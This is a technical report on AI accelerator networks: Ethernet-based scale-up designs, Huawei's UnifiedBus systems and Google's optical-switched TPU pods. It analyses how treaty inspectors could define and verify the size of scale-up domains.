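Ordinary headers also take up a lot of room in small transfers. Vaidya counts 34 bytes of Ethernet and internet headers on each packet, enough to address machines all over the world. A 64-byte transfer would then make up only 65% of the bytes sent (64 ÷ 98). A scale-up network has to distinguish about a thousand chips, so it can use much shorter headers. EE World's *ESUN IP supports 1.6T AI networking* describes circuits from the chip-design company Synopsys that use a 4-byte header, which would raise the transfer's share to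 94% at best.

The remaining weakness is delay. Designers reduce it by leaving features out of the switch and using a shorter error-correcting code, so the receiver waits for less data before checking a block. Semiconductor Engineering puts the delay of both UALink and the new Ethernet designs below 500 ns, and possibly between 100 and 300 ns.

These additions do not make a port permanently scale-up. According to Vaidya, the two devices on a cable negotiate whether to use retry and credits, and short headers can travel on the same wire as ordinary ones. An inspector who found these features in a switch's specifications would still not know which ports were using them.

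### Three efforts to adapt it

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its specification in June 2025. *The New AI Networks* (Bennett and Patel, 2025) reviews the 565-page document, most of which describes a transport, the set of rules two endpoints use to make sure data arrives. Network adapters carry out these rules, and existing switches can forward the traffic. The consortium wrote the rules mainly for scale-out networks with several switch tiers, tens of thousands of endpoints and round trips of 1 to 20 microseconds.

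An Ultra Ethernet adapter spreads its messages over many parallel paths, and the receiver controls how much each sender may send. If a switch's queue grows too long, the switch can cut the data off a packet and forward only the header, so the receiver quickly detects what is missing. An 800-gigabit adapter might connect its eight lanes to eight different 512-port switches, joining 512 endpoints through a single tier. Vaidya also draws scale-up domains of 128 to 512 chips or more with one tier of parallel switches, so counting tiers would not always distinguish scale-up from scale-out networks.

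Ultra Ethernet also assigns every endpoint to a job, and endpoints can exchange data only within the same job. A trusted management service sets up the jobs and can give them encryption keys. This resembles O'Gara and colleagues' suggestion to issue keys only to permitted groups of chips, except that the cluster's owner would normally run the service.

The Ultra Ethernet specification, written for scale-out networks, includes link-level retry and credits as optional features. Bennett and Patel thought these features unnecessary in a scale-out network and predicted that they would never be widely used. By August 2026, however, Vaidya's slides showed Ultra Ethernet's link layer as the base of Broadcom's scale-up design. The slides also list ULN, a scale-up transport from the Ultra Ethernet consortium.

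Broadcom designed Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE) for memory access among up to 1,024 accelerators connected by a single tier of switches. According to Bennett and Patel, the specification is only 20 pages long because it leaves flow control, data integrity and encryption to Ethernet, and leaves balancing traffic between switches to software on the accelerators. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares hardware designs, now hosts the transport under the name SUE-T.

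Broadcom also built a 51.2 Tbit/s switch chip, the Tomahawk Ultra, for this kind of network. In Vaidya's measurements, data passed through it in less than 250 ns on every port. IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom’s Open Ethernet Fabric* assigns the Tomahawk Ultra to scale-up networks inside a rack and the larger Tomahawk 6 to scale-out. HPE's Helios racks, however, use the Tomahawk 6 for scale-up.

The Open Compute Project announced a companion effort, Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), in October 2025. SUE-T runs on the accelerators and makes sure data arrives, while ESUN covers the layers underneath, including the short headers, retry and credits, in both accelerators and switches. Hasan Siraj of Broadcom told Semiconductor Engineering that ESUN would provide guidelines for using Ethernet for scale-up, not a new standard.

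ESUN was still unfinished at the end of October 2025. Since then, Synopsys has begun offering ready-made ESUN circuits to chip designers, and a chart in Vaidya's August 2026 slides labels one header "ESUN_V1". Companies evidently consider a first version stable enough to build on, but this doesn't prove that the Open Compute Project has approved a final specification. Semiconductor Engineering reports speculation that ESUN and Ultra Ethernet will merge, since both use the same link features.

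Vaidya notes that designers are already putting different transports on top of these shared lower layers. AMD's UALoE is one, and Huawei has an Ethernet variant of its own network.

### Gaudi 3 and its 24 identical ports

Each Gaudi 3 chip has 24 Ethernet ports of 200 Gbit/s, according to Intel's network documentation. In an eight-chip server, each chip uses 21 ports to connect to the other seven without a switch, with three ports per neighbour. The remaining three ports connect to ordinary Ethernet switches outside the server. Each port carries 25 GB/s each way, so a chip has 525 GB/s inside the server and 75 GB/s outside, a ratio of 7 to 1.

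This result depends on adding up all the ports. Any two chips in a server are connected by only three ports, or 75 GB/s, which is also what one chip can send out of the server. A chip sending to one partner at a time has the same rated speed whether the partner is in the next slot or in another rack, unless software relays some of the data through the other chips. An inspector who measured transfers between pairs of chips could therefore find no drop in speed at the server's edge.

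The step also disappears when chips combine gradients across many servers. Suppose each chip holds 6 GB of gradients. The eight chips in a server first split the adding, each summing one eighth of the gradients. Each chip sends the other seven eighths of its data, 5.25 GB, to its neighbours, which takes 10 milliseconds at 525 GB/s. It then combines its 0.75 GB share with those of the matching chips in other servers, which takes about 10 milliseconds at 75 GB/s. Distributing the finished sums repeats both exchanges in reverse.

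Software can overlap the two stages so that the slower network does not delay the faster one. Intel therefore gives a theoretical peak of 600 GB/s for this operation across several servers. When each chip sends different data to every other chip, as in expert parallelism, Intel's peak is 75 GB/s. The server boundary thus severely limits one way of dividing the work but hardly affects another.

Other versions of the chip show how much the wiring affects the result. Habana, which Intel bought to obtain the Gaudi line, described the first Gaudi as having ten 100 Gbit/s ports, seven inside the server and three outside. That gives a step of only 2.3, which would fail both the fivefold and threefold tests, although the server contained the same number of chips. An Intel technical paper describes a plug-in card version of Gaudi 3 with two 400 Gbit/s scale-out ports, totalling 100 GB/s, compared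 with 75 GB/s in the standard server.

Even Intel does not always separate the two groups of ports. On a product page, it claims 33% more throughput "for robust scale-up" than Nvidia's H100 by comparing the 1,200 GB/s of all 24 Gaudi ports with the H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink, counting both directions in each figure. Without the three outside ports, Gaudi's total is 1,050 GB/s and its advantage is 17%.

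The Gaudi server would not count as a domain under a rule based on memory access. Intel's reference design describes all 24 ports as using RDMA over Ethernet, which counts as message passing, so chips exchange data the same way inside and outside the server. A rule based on protocol would fail for the same reason. Rules based on the enclosure and on total bandwidth per chip would still give the expected domain of eight chips.

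### Maia 200 and its network of 6,144 chips

In January 2026 Microsoft announced the Maia 200, an inference chip that it says will run OpenAI's models, among others. Dighe and Levin (2026), in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, describe an on-chip network controller that can send 1,400 GB/s each way, so the server needs no separate network adapters. The data travels over standard Ethernet using Microsoft's own transport protocol, the AI Transport Layer.

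Direct links join Microsoft's Maia 200 chips in groups of four, without a switch. Two tiers of Ethernet switches connect these groups, for a total of up to 6,144 accelerators in 1,536 trays. Microsoft's announcement, *Maia 200*, calls the whole arrangement a "two-tier scale-up network". The maximum of 6,144 is more than three times the 2,000 chips that Vaidya gives as the upper limit for scale-up networks. According to NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*, the previous chip's domain already had 2,304 accelerators.

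The size of the change in bandwidth depends on where one places the boundary. Dighe and Levin do not say how the 1,400 GB/s is divided between the direct links and the switches. NAND Research reports that each chip has 56 lanes, with nine leading to its three neighbours and 47 to the switches. That works out to 25 GB/s per lane one way, so each chip would have 225 GB/s over direct links and 1,175 GB/s through switches.

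| Edge | Inside, GB/s per chip | Outside, GB/s per chip | Bandwidth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Gaudi, server of 8 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 2.3 |
| Gaudi 3, server of 8 | 525 | 75 | 7 |
| Maia 200, group of 4, direct links only | 225 | 1,175 | 0.2 |
| Maia 200, group of 4, all links | 1,400 | 1,175 | 1.2 |
| Maia 200, network of 6,144 | 1,400 | No separate scale-out network | Cannot be calculated |

All speeds are one-way. The lane counts are uncertain because 47 lanes do not divide evenly among the eight parallel sets of switches that NAND Research describes. Dighe and Levin also say that the heaviest traffic stays within the groups of four, which would be odd if the direct links had so small a share of the bandwidth. If NAND Research is right, though, a test that looked for a large drop in bandwidth would miss the group of four and find no boundary before the end of the network.

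Bandwidth may also drop between the two tiers of switches. Dighe and Levin write that inference does not need the extreme all-to-all traffic of training, and that Microsoft avoided "overengineering the fabric". If the links to the upper tier carried a fifth of the full bandwidth, a test based on a fivefold drop would put the boundary around each group of trays that shared the lower switches, and the domain would shrink from 6,144 chips to perhaps a few hundred.

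Memory access does not clearly mark the boundary either. Dighe and Levin describe engines that send and receive blocks of data over the network, but do not mention load and store instructions that reach another chip's memory. Going by that description, a strict memory-access rule might treat each Maia chip as a separate domain.

The engineers' functional test gives a different boundary. The Maia's switched links provide well over the 235 to 470 GB/s per chip that Xu and colleagues estimated for Llama 3.1 405B. Any of the 6,144 chips could therefore form a scale-up group for that model, if the delay is short enough and the upper tier does not restrict traffic too much. Gaudi 3 has enough bandwidth for the model inside its server but not outside it.

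A cap on the cables leaving each rack would limit connections within Microsoft's scale-up network, which spans racks. This may do less harm than it seems, because legitimate users rarely need so large a domain. A Maia 200 has 216 GB of memory, so a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each would fit on 13 chips, or four trays, before counting the working memory needed to serve users. An owner could serve users from within a rack and lose little, as Scher and Thiergart assumed for their pods of 128. But Microsoft also advertises the network for spreading very large models across racks, and the cap would rule that out.

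### Companies that sell both networks

In June 2026, Arista introduced a series of Ethernet switches for both scale-up and scale-out. In its announcement, Arista promised consistent connections within and between racks, for "compute and memory semantics". In the same announcement, a Microsoft executive linked the companies' joint work on faster Ethernet ports to both Microsoft's Maia chips and its largest AI data centres.

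On 7 October 2026, Arista announced a more specialised scale-up design, the Etherlink SU-144, as part of its work on ESUN. It connects up to 144 accelerators in one rack, with a single switch between any two, and up to 1,024 across several racks. Manufacturers can put the switch cards in a chassis behind the servers, run cables along the back of the rack, or build a separate switching system that links racks. Arista announced racks of scale-out switches alongside it, and customers can run the same network operating system on both.

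The rack version would slightly exceed a treaty limit of 128 chips, while the version that spans racks would exceed it eightfold. Arista is not tied to one accelerator maker and names AMD, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm among its partners, so customers can choose the size of a domain when they order switches. An inspector therefore could not determine the domain's size from the accelerator model.

Upscale AI, a start-up with Nvidia among its investors, presented its Token Fabric in the same week. *Nvidia-backed Upscale takes on AI networking silos with Token Fabric* (Kerner, 2026) says it combines the company's own scale-up switch chip, scale-out systems based on Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet, and common software to operate both. The company had announced the scale-out systems in March (Upscale AI, 2026).

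ServerNews reports that the scale-up chip, SkyFabriX, has a capacity of 115.2 Tbit/s, enough for 576 lanes of 200 Gbit/s. One tier of these chips could therefore connect 576 accelerators if each had a single lane to every switch. The chip supports ESUN, SUE-T, UALink, UALink over Ethernet and ordinary Ethernet, over copper or optical cables, so an inspector could not tell which protocol is in use just by identifying the switch. Only early-access customers can try the system so far, and Upscale AI plans a full release in early 2027.

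The management software may help inspectors more than the switches do. UALink's software covers a single domain, but one program controls both of Token Fabric's networks. An inspector could therefore get the layout of a whole Token Fabric cluster from one place, although the owner would still control the records.

Cornelis, another network company, announced a design in September 2026 that uses UALink for scale-up and Ultra Ethernet for scale-out. According to ServerNews, the network can add up partial results and compress gradients in transit. Bandwidth caps have to account for this kind of compression, which the network would supply without any change to the training software.

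### Will the two networks merge?

The case for convergence rests on these products and on the economics of Ethernet. Many companies make Ethernet parts, and an operator who uses Ethernet everywhere can keep one set of tools and skills. SiliconANGLE's *The AI supersystem shift* (2026) argues that the network has become the backplane of a single large machine rather than a separate layer of infrastructure.

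Nvidia disagrees. It calls both networks essential and says "they solve different problems": the scale-out network carries data parallelism, and the scale-up network carries the traffic most sensitive to delay. Shainer likewise argues that no single network can serve every layer of an AI data centre. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the distinction, because it sells NVLink for scale-up and InfiniBand or Spectrum-X for scale-out.

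There is also an engineering argument that does not depend on Nvidia's interests. Credits work well when only one switch separates two chips. In a network with several tiers, a slow receiver that withholds credits causes a queue in the switch before it, which then withholds credits from the switches behind it. The blockage spreads and delays traffic to other destinations. Vaidya calls the result a congestion tree. Bennett and Patel report that the Ultra Ethernet specification discourages credits when its own congestion control is in use, because the two interfere with each other.

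Broadcom's product range supports the same conclusion. It sells Ethernet for both purposes, but Vaidya's slides list different transports and error-correcting codes for each, and the company designed the Tomahawk Ultra separately from the Tomahawk 6. Token Fabric also uses different switch chips for its two halves.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The ports, cables, basic frame format and management tools are converging, but scale-up and scale-out networks still handle losses and congestion differently, and probably will for as long as scale-out networks need more tiers. Maia 200 is the main exception, since it uses a single two-tier network with no scale-out network beyond it, but Microsoft built it for inference and expects less demanding traffic than in training. Even if Nvidia is right about how engineers will keep using the networks, an inspector might not be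 able to tell them apart by looking at the equipment.

### Reading the cabling plan

When the ports are identical, the cables determine what each one does. For example, a tray could use 48 of the Maia's 56 lanes for the three neighbours and eight for the switches, which would give each chip 1,200 GB/s inside the group of four and 200 GB/s outside. The bandwidth step would be 6, which would put a clear boundary around a group that seemed to have none, without any change to the chip.

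For Gaudi 3, the server's circuit board fixes most of this choice. An owner cannot easily move the 21 inner ports, so an inspector can tell the split from the server model. In a network of switches and cables, the owner can change the layout on site. Suppose a hall contains 32 trays of Maia 200, or 128 chips, connected to one tier of switches. If those switches have no cables to other accelerators, the domain has 128 chips and would fit Scher and Thiergart's pod. If the owner runs cables from the switches' spare ports to an upper tier that other halls also use, the domain could grow to 6,144 chips with no change to the list of chips and trays in the first hall.

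An inspector would therefore need the cabling plan as well as the inventory, and some way to check the plan. Ethernet switches normally record which device is at the other end of each cable, so an inspector could quickly compare those records with the plan, but the owner controls the software that reports them. Tracing every cable by hand in a network of 6,144 chips would take a long time, so inspectors would probably trace a random sample and look closely at every cable that leaves the declared group.

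Ethernet does simplify one part of an imposed boundary. In Nvidia's planned NVL576, inspectors would need separate limiters for the NVLink and scale-out cables that leave a rack. Where both networks use Ethernet, one type of limiter could work on all the cables, provided that it could handle the short headers and credits of the scale-up links. Ordinary equipment might not be able to handle them. An executive at Upscale AI told Semiconductor Engineering that traditional Ethernet switches drop a packet if its format varies even slightly from the one they expect. A limiter that did the same would block all traffic on the link, including the small amount that the treaty meant to allow.

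## Huawei's UnifiedBus

Ethernet lets operators use one kind of port both inside and between racks. Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend accelerators, wants to go further and use its own protocol, UnifiedBus (UB), for nearly every connection in a data centre. CloudMatrix 384, its first large system to use UB, joins 384 accelerators in one scale-up domain, and Huawei has announced domains of 8,192 and 15,488. A network of that size can have several levels with different speeds, so the number of chips in a domain may be a poor measure of how closely any two of them can work together.

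### One protocol for every connection

A conventional AI server uses one protocol between its main processors and its accelerators, another between accelerators and a third to reach other servers. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu et al., 2025), a Huawei paper on data-centre networks, describes a design that uses UnifiedBus (UB) for all three, which avoids converting data between protocols. Main processors, accelerators and small switches all contain the same interface circuit. An accelerator has 72 UB lanes and a main processor has 32. The lanes are interchangeable, so the designer decides how many lead to other accelerators, to main processors or out of the rack.

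Huawei's slides list PCIe, NVLink, InfiniBand and network storage protocols among those that UB should cover. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei to open source its UB-Mesh data center-scale interconnect soon* (2025), Huawei also wants UB to replace TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic.

UB supports both memory access and message passing over the same cable, so an inspector could not tell from the link alone which one the owner's software uses.

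CRN Asia's *Huawei's open-source gambit* (2025) reports that Huawei opened the UB 2.0 specification to other companies in September 2025. In December, Huawei published its *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) under a licence that lets anyone share and adapt it. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification* (2026), which calls UB by its Chinese name, Lingqu, reports a revised version in May 2026.

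This openness makes it harder to estimate the number of domains from switch sales, a method that might work for NVLink because Nvidia supplies all the switches. If other companies started making UB switches, a verification agency would need sales reports from each of them. Some of the switches might not be in AI systems, because Huawei's 2025 roadmap, as listed by Converge Digest, included a UB system of general-purpose computers for customers such as banks.

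### The three networks of CloudMatrix 384

The main description of CloudMatrix 384 is *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* by Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Huawei. The rest work at SiliconFlow, which helped Huawei optimise the software. The system has 48 servers, each with eight Ascend 910 accelerators and four main processors. Twelve racks hold the servers, and four more hold switches.

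| Network | What it connects | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| UB | All 384 accelerators and 192 main processors | Tensor and expert parallelism, shared memory |
| RDMA over Ethernet | Accelerators, inside the system and beyond it | Traffic between systems, some large transfers within one |
| Virtual private cloud | Servers and the rest of the data centre | Management, storage, users' requests |

The UB network has two tiers of switches. Each server contains seven UB switch chips, each with 16 links to the upper tier. The upper tier has 112 switch chips with 48 ports each. Every server uses one port on each of these chips, which limits the domain to 48 servers.

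Zuo and colleagues designed the links leaving a server to match the UB capacity inside it. They report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within one, and that the extra delay is under 1 microsecond. If a drop in bandwidth defined the boundary, it would therefore fall at the edge of the 384 chips rather than at the edge of each server.

Their measurements of expert traffic support this. In the table, Dispatch sends each token to its experts and Combine returns the results. Each accelerator package contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, and the software treats each die as a separate device.

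| Dies taking part | Fewest servers that could hold them | Dispatch, GB/s per die | Combine, GB/s per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 71 | 131 |
| 16 | 1 | 63 | 117 |
| 32 | 2 | 62 | 105 |
| 256 | 16 | 54 | 103 |

Speeds decline as the group grows, but they don't drop abruptly when it becomes too big for one server. Bandwidth falls at least as much from 8 dies to 16 as it does from 16 to 32. Zuo and colleagues attribute the decline in Dispatch at large sizes to their software. All these figures come from Huawei and SiliconFlow, and no independent laboratory appears to have reproduced them.

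The step at the edge of the whole system is less certain. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), by Huawei's xDeepServe team, puts UB's bandwidth at "several times" that of the RDMA network. In the paper's measurements with 256 dies, each accelerator handled 108 GB/s in Dispatch and 206 GB/s in Combine. Nvidia's H800 chips reached 39 and 40 GB/s in the same operations over a 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand network. If CloudMatrix's RDMA network performed about as well as the H800s' InfiniBand, the step would be roughly a factor of 3 for Dispatch and 5 for Combine. The step in rated speeds is probably larger, since software held Dispatch back.

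On this estimate, a rule that required a fivefold drop could miss the edge, depending on which operation the inspector measured. A rule based on rated speeds would avoid that problem, but the size of the drop would still depend on which adapters the owner chose, as it does for Nvidia's racks.

Traffic on the RDMA network does not always leave the domain either. When a model serves users, one group of chips often reads the prompt and another writes the reply, so the first group must pass its intermediate results to the second. Zuo and colleagues send this data over the RDMA network to keep it away from the expert traffic, even when both groups belong to the same CloudMatrix. The xDeepServe team describes sending it over UB instead. An inspector who counted all RDMA traffic as traffic between domains would miscount the transfers that Zuo and colleagues' system makes within a single CloudMatrix.

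In one experiment, Zuo and colleagues used 256 of the 384 accelerators, with one group of 160 writing replies and six groups of 16 reading prompts. By the engineers' functional test, each of these seven groups was a separate scale-up group within a single domain. Huawei's management software can also combine servers into smaller logical systems, much like the virtual pods on AMD's racks.

Most jobs do not need the full domain. Zuo and colleagues simulated future demand from production records, treating each job as one or more blocks of chips that had to stay within one system. With an average block of about 10 chips, a 384-chip system could use over 94% of its accelerators, compared with less than 91% for a 224-chip system. A larger domain leaves fewer chips unused in the gaps between jobs, which is part of its value even if no single model needs all 384.

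An inspector could more easily impose a boundary on CloudMatrix than identify an existing one. All UB traffic between servers passes through the four switch racks, so disconnecting them would split the system into 48 UB domains of eight accelerators, each still connected by the switches inside its server. The inspector would also have to limit the RDMA and virtual private cloud networks, which reach every server by other routes.

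### How a chip uses distant memory

The UB network gives CloudMatrix a single address space covering the memory on every accelerator and the main memory in every server. When a program accesses an address, the switches route the request to the memory that holds it.

Accelerators can move data in two ways, according to the xDeepServe paper. For small transfers, a processing core copies data through a buffer of a few hundred kilobytes, and the copy starts quickly. For large ones, a separate engine moves up to several gigabytes at a time but takes longer to start.

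The team built its message-passing software on top of this shared memory. To send data, a core on chip A copies it into the buffer and writes it directly into a reserved part of chip B's memory. It then updates a counter, also in chip B's memory, to show how much has arrived. Chip B checks the counter repeatedly and, when it finds new data, copies it to its final place and writes an acknowledgement into chip A's memory. Transfers of less than 1 MB between dies in different servers took under 20 microseconds, even with only two cores doing the copying.

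The programmer writes this as a send and a receive, but the hardware carries it out as a series of memory accesses without a network adapter. A rule based on memory access would have to depend on what the hardware allows, because the names of the software's operations could be misleading.

The shared main memory also affects rules that count memory. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for CloudMatrix, lists 64 GB of fast memory per die, so the eight two-die accelerators in one server have 1,024 GB. That is below the 1,280 GB limit that MIRI added to its draft treaty. The limit counts only memory on accelerators, so it would leave out the main memory that UB lets them access.

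### Several levels inside one domain

Liao and colleagues' UB-Mesh design for larger systems deliberately gives up CloudMatrix's nearly uniform access between accelerators. They analysed the traffic from training a Huawei mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. About 97% came from tensor parallelism and sequence parallelism, which splits a long text among several chips. Tensor parallelism usually exchanges data among 8 to 64 neighbouring chips. Data parallelism needs long-distance links but accounted for less than 2% of the traffic. Other models will have a different mix, especially if they rely more on expert parallelism.

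The design therefore provides the most bandwidth over short distances and progressively less over longer ones, a pattern known as tapering. It has four levels:

- A board holds eight accelerators, each with a direct link to the other seven.
- A rack holds eight boards. Each accelerator also has a direct link to the one in the same position on every other board, which gives it 14 direct neighbours. To reach any of the other 49, it sends data through an accelerator in between.
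- Sixteen racks form a pod of 1,024 accelerators, arranged in a four-by-four grid. Each rack connects directly to the three others in its row and the three others in its column.
- Large switches join pods into a "SuperPod" of about 8,000 accelerators.

These pods are not the pods of verification proposals, since Huawei reduces the outside bandwidth to save money and leaves enough for joint training.

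The taper follows from the number of lanes. By default, each accelerator uses 16 of its 72 lanes for traffic leaving the rack, which gives the rack 1,024 outside lanes. The direct links to six other racks take 128 lanes each, or 768 in total. If the rack uses all its outside lanes, the remaining 256 go to the switches between pods, which is four per accelerator.

| Where the boundary goes | Accelerators inside | Lanes per accelerator that stay inside | Lanes per accelerator that leave | Bandwidth step |
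|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the rack | 64 | 56 | 16 | 3.5 |
| Edge of the pod | 1,024 | 68 | 4 | 17 |

A rule that set the boundary at a fivefold drop in bandwidth would put it around 1,024 accelerators, beyond the rack. A threefold threshold would put it at 64. Liao and colleagues describe the whole SuperPod as one high-bandwidth domain, which would put the boundary at about 8,000.

The owner's choices can move these edges, because the design lets a manufacturer assign lanes differently for different kinds of training. If each accelerator had 8 outside lanes instead of 16, the step at the edge of the rack would be eightfold, and the fivefold rule would put the boundary there too.

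Huawei's simulations suggest that changing the number of outside lanes hardly matters for training. For texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, doubling the outside lanes from 8 to 16 improved performance by only 0.44%. For longer texts, doubling them again to 32 added 1.85%. The default design performed within about 7% of a network that gave every accelerator equal bandwidth everywhere, while using 98% fewer large switches. These results come from Huawei's own simulator, which Liao and colleagues had aligned with prototype hardware, and a full-scale system may perform differently.

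If the simulations are right, halving the bandwidth between racks would barely reduce performance, so tapering bandwidth within a domain is not the same as imposing a boundary.

### The Atlas SuperPoDs

Huawei announced two much larger products in September 2025, the Atlas 950 and Atlas 960 SuperPoDs. It defines a SuperPoD as a single logical machine made up of many physical ones. The Atlas 950 would have 8,192 accelerators and the Atlas 960 would have 15,488, according to TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). Huawei also announced SuperClusters of more than 500,000 and more than a million accelerators, which would combine many SuperPoDs.

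| System | Accelerators | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | In use at Huawei Cloud |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | More than 500,000 | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | More than 1 million | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2027 |

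The planned dates come from Converge Digest's account of the 2025 announcement. CloudMatrix 384 is the only system in the table with clear evidence of regular use. The xDeepServe team describes running DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and other models on it for paying customers. Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025) describes a plan to expand CloudMatrix from 384 to 8,192 accelerators.

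Huawei (2026) showed the Atlas 950 at the Mobile World Congress trade fair in Barcelona and said it would link up to 8,192 accelerators with unified memory addressing. It is unclear whether any customer had received the full system by December 2026.

Gizmochina (2025) reports a claimed bandwidth of 16.3 petabytes per second for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, or about 2,000 GB/s per accelerator. The report does not specify whether this counts one direction or both. If it counts both, each accelerator can send about 1,000 GB/s, slightly more than a chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack sends over NVLink.

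A total like this does not show how the bandwidth tapers, because it would be the same whether every lane stayed inside a rack or every lane left it. The Atlas 950's 8,192 accelerators match the 128 racks of 64 that Liao and colleagues simulated, and Huawei (2025) listed 8,192 as a size in its Hot Chips slides on UB-Mesh. These matches make it plausible that the Atlas 950 follows the UB-Mesh design, but they do not establish its topology.

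If it does, with the default taper, each accelerator could send about 1,000 GB/s in total, of which about 220 GB/s could leave the rack and 56 GB/s could leave the pod. An H100 typically has 50 GB/s to its scale-out network. Accelerators in different pods would share a domain, an address space and a protocol, but the bandwidth between them would be only about what chips had on an ordinary scale-out network a few years earlier.

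An inspector given only the count of 8,192 would miss this difference, and would not see that groups of 64 and 1,024 inside the domain could do work that the whole domain could not do as quickly. A list of levels, with the number of accelerators in each and the bandwidth leaving it, would be more informative. The same kind of list would also describe CloudMatrix, where the bandwidth hardly changes between the server and the full system.

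### Joining SuperPoDs into clusters

The Atlas 950 SuperCluster would need about 64 SuperPoDs, with 524,288 accelerators in total. Liao and colleagues write that a SuperPod can connect to the wider data-centre network either directly from its racks through UB switches or from its servers' main processors through network adapters. They expect the larger network to carry mainly data-parallel traffic and to reach 100,000 accelerators or more.

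Huawei also has UB over Ethernet, which carries UB traffic across an Ethernet network. CloudMatrix can already use it on its virtual private cloud network. For traffic between systems, Zuo and colleagues considered running RDMA over UB, which would have created a single UB domain inside and outside each CloudMatrix. They chose RDMA over Ethernet because existing software supported it, so the protocol changes at the edge of CloudMatrix for compatibility, not because of a technical limit.

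A protocol-based rule would give unstable results here. If Huawei joined 64 SuperPoDs using ordinary Ethernet, they would count as 64 domains of 8,192 accelerators each. If it used UB over Ethernet, they could count as one domain of more than half a million accelerators, even with the same Ethernet switches and cables and no more bandwidth per accelerator. A rule that excluded Ethernet would restore the count to 64, but would also exclude AMD's Helios and other scale-up networks that run on Ethernet.

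Memory access might give a more stable boundary, but only if the address space ended at the SuperPoD, and UB's designers want to extend it. Huawei's Hot Chips slides list future system sizes from 64 to 8,192, then 32,768, then one million with a question mark.

A treaty that capped domains at 72 accelerators, the size of Nvidia's current racks, would allow a single 64-accelerator UB-Mesh rack but prohibit its links to other racks. The owner of a CloudMatrix 384 would have to split it into at least six groups, which its upper tier of switches is designed to avoid. An Atlas 950 would exceed the cap more than a hundredfold, even if its pods were linked only at scale-out speeds.

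## Optical circuit switches and Google's TPU pods

Nvidia's planned multi-rack systems and Huawei's SuperPoDs use optical fibre to extend a scale-up network beyond one rack, but adding a rack to the domain still means running cables to it. Google places optical circuit switches between the racks of its TPU pods, so its software can join racks into one domain or separate them without recabling. The largest of these pods has 9,600 chips, and Google divides its pods among jobs of many sizes.

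### How an optical circuit switch works

An ordinary switch converts incoming light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet and sends the packet out through the right port. An optical circuit switch uses tiny mirrors to reflect light from one fibre to another, without converting it or reading addresses. Software chooses the exit fibre by tilting the mirrors. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's own model, Palomar, which has 128 ports for traffic and eight spares for testing and repairs. Each port connects to only one other port at a time, and the light follows that path until the software changes it. According to *Mission Apollo* (2022), Google's account of the technology, the control software uses camera images to steer the mirrors.

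A Google engineer noted in the abstract for a talk, Stanford EE's *Lightwave Fabrics*, that the same switch works at any data rate because the mirrors reflect whatever arrives. It also needs very little power, just enough to hold the mirrors in position. In the TPU v4 system, all the optical parts together, including fibres and plug-in modules, account for less than 5% of the cost and 3% of the power. But the switch never reads packets, so an inspector cannot use it to find out how much data passed through.

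Mirror-based optical switches are slow to change connections by network standards. *PULSE* (2020), which proposes a much faster optical switch, puts their delay at about 27 milliseconds, long enough for more than a million small packets of about 20 nanoseconds each to pass. Mirror-based switches therefore suit connections that stay in place for a long time, such as those of a training job. Optical switches that can redirect individual packets exist in laboratories, but *Mission Apollo* judged them immature in 2022.

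Co-packaged optics, which Nvidia plans for some of its later systems, differs from optical circuit switching because it changes only where signals are converted to light. Gazettabyte's *Drut's agile optical fabric for the data centre* reports that Tencent planned to adopt a version of Broadcom's Tomahawk 4 switch with co-packaged optics. That chip still reads and forwards packets like any other Tomahawk 4. Co-packaged optics can make a domain larger, but it does not let the owner rearrange the fibres by command.

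An optical circuit switch does not always belong to a scale-up network either. Google also uses them in its general data-centre network, where *Mission Apollo* reports millions of ports. Other companies sell them too, including Huawei, which launched one for data centres in 2024, according to *Leaf-centric Logical Topology Design for OCS-based GPU Clusters* (2026). An inspector who found one would have to trace its fibres to learn which network it served.

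### Cubes and pods

Every TPU contains a router with links to its neighbours, so TPUs can exchange data without separate switch chips. Google calls these links the Inter-Chip Interconnect (ICI). Data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between. Since TPU v4, each chip in Google's training systems has had six links, one in each direction along three axes. The last chip in every row connects back to the first, which makes the network a three-dimensional torus.

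The building block is a cube of 64 chips, four along each edge. The cube and its 16 host machines fill one rack, and copper cables connect the chips inside. Google also considered a cube of 512 chips, but that would have needed several racks. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outward links, so 96 optical links leave the rack.

Matching links on opposite faces of a cube must run to the same optical switch to close the rings of the torus. Each cube therefore uses two ports on each of 48 switches. Each switch has 128 ports, so the switches can connect at most 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips. An inspector could work out this physical limit by counting ports.

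*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) lists the pod sizes and link speeds of five TPU generations. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) covers the TPU 8t, which Google announced in April 2026.

| Generation | Chips in a full pod | Links between racks | One-way bandwidth per chip, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 256 | Fixed | 248 |
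| TPU v3 | 1,024 | Fixed | 280 |
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | Optical switches | 300 |
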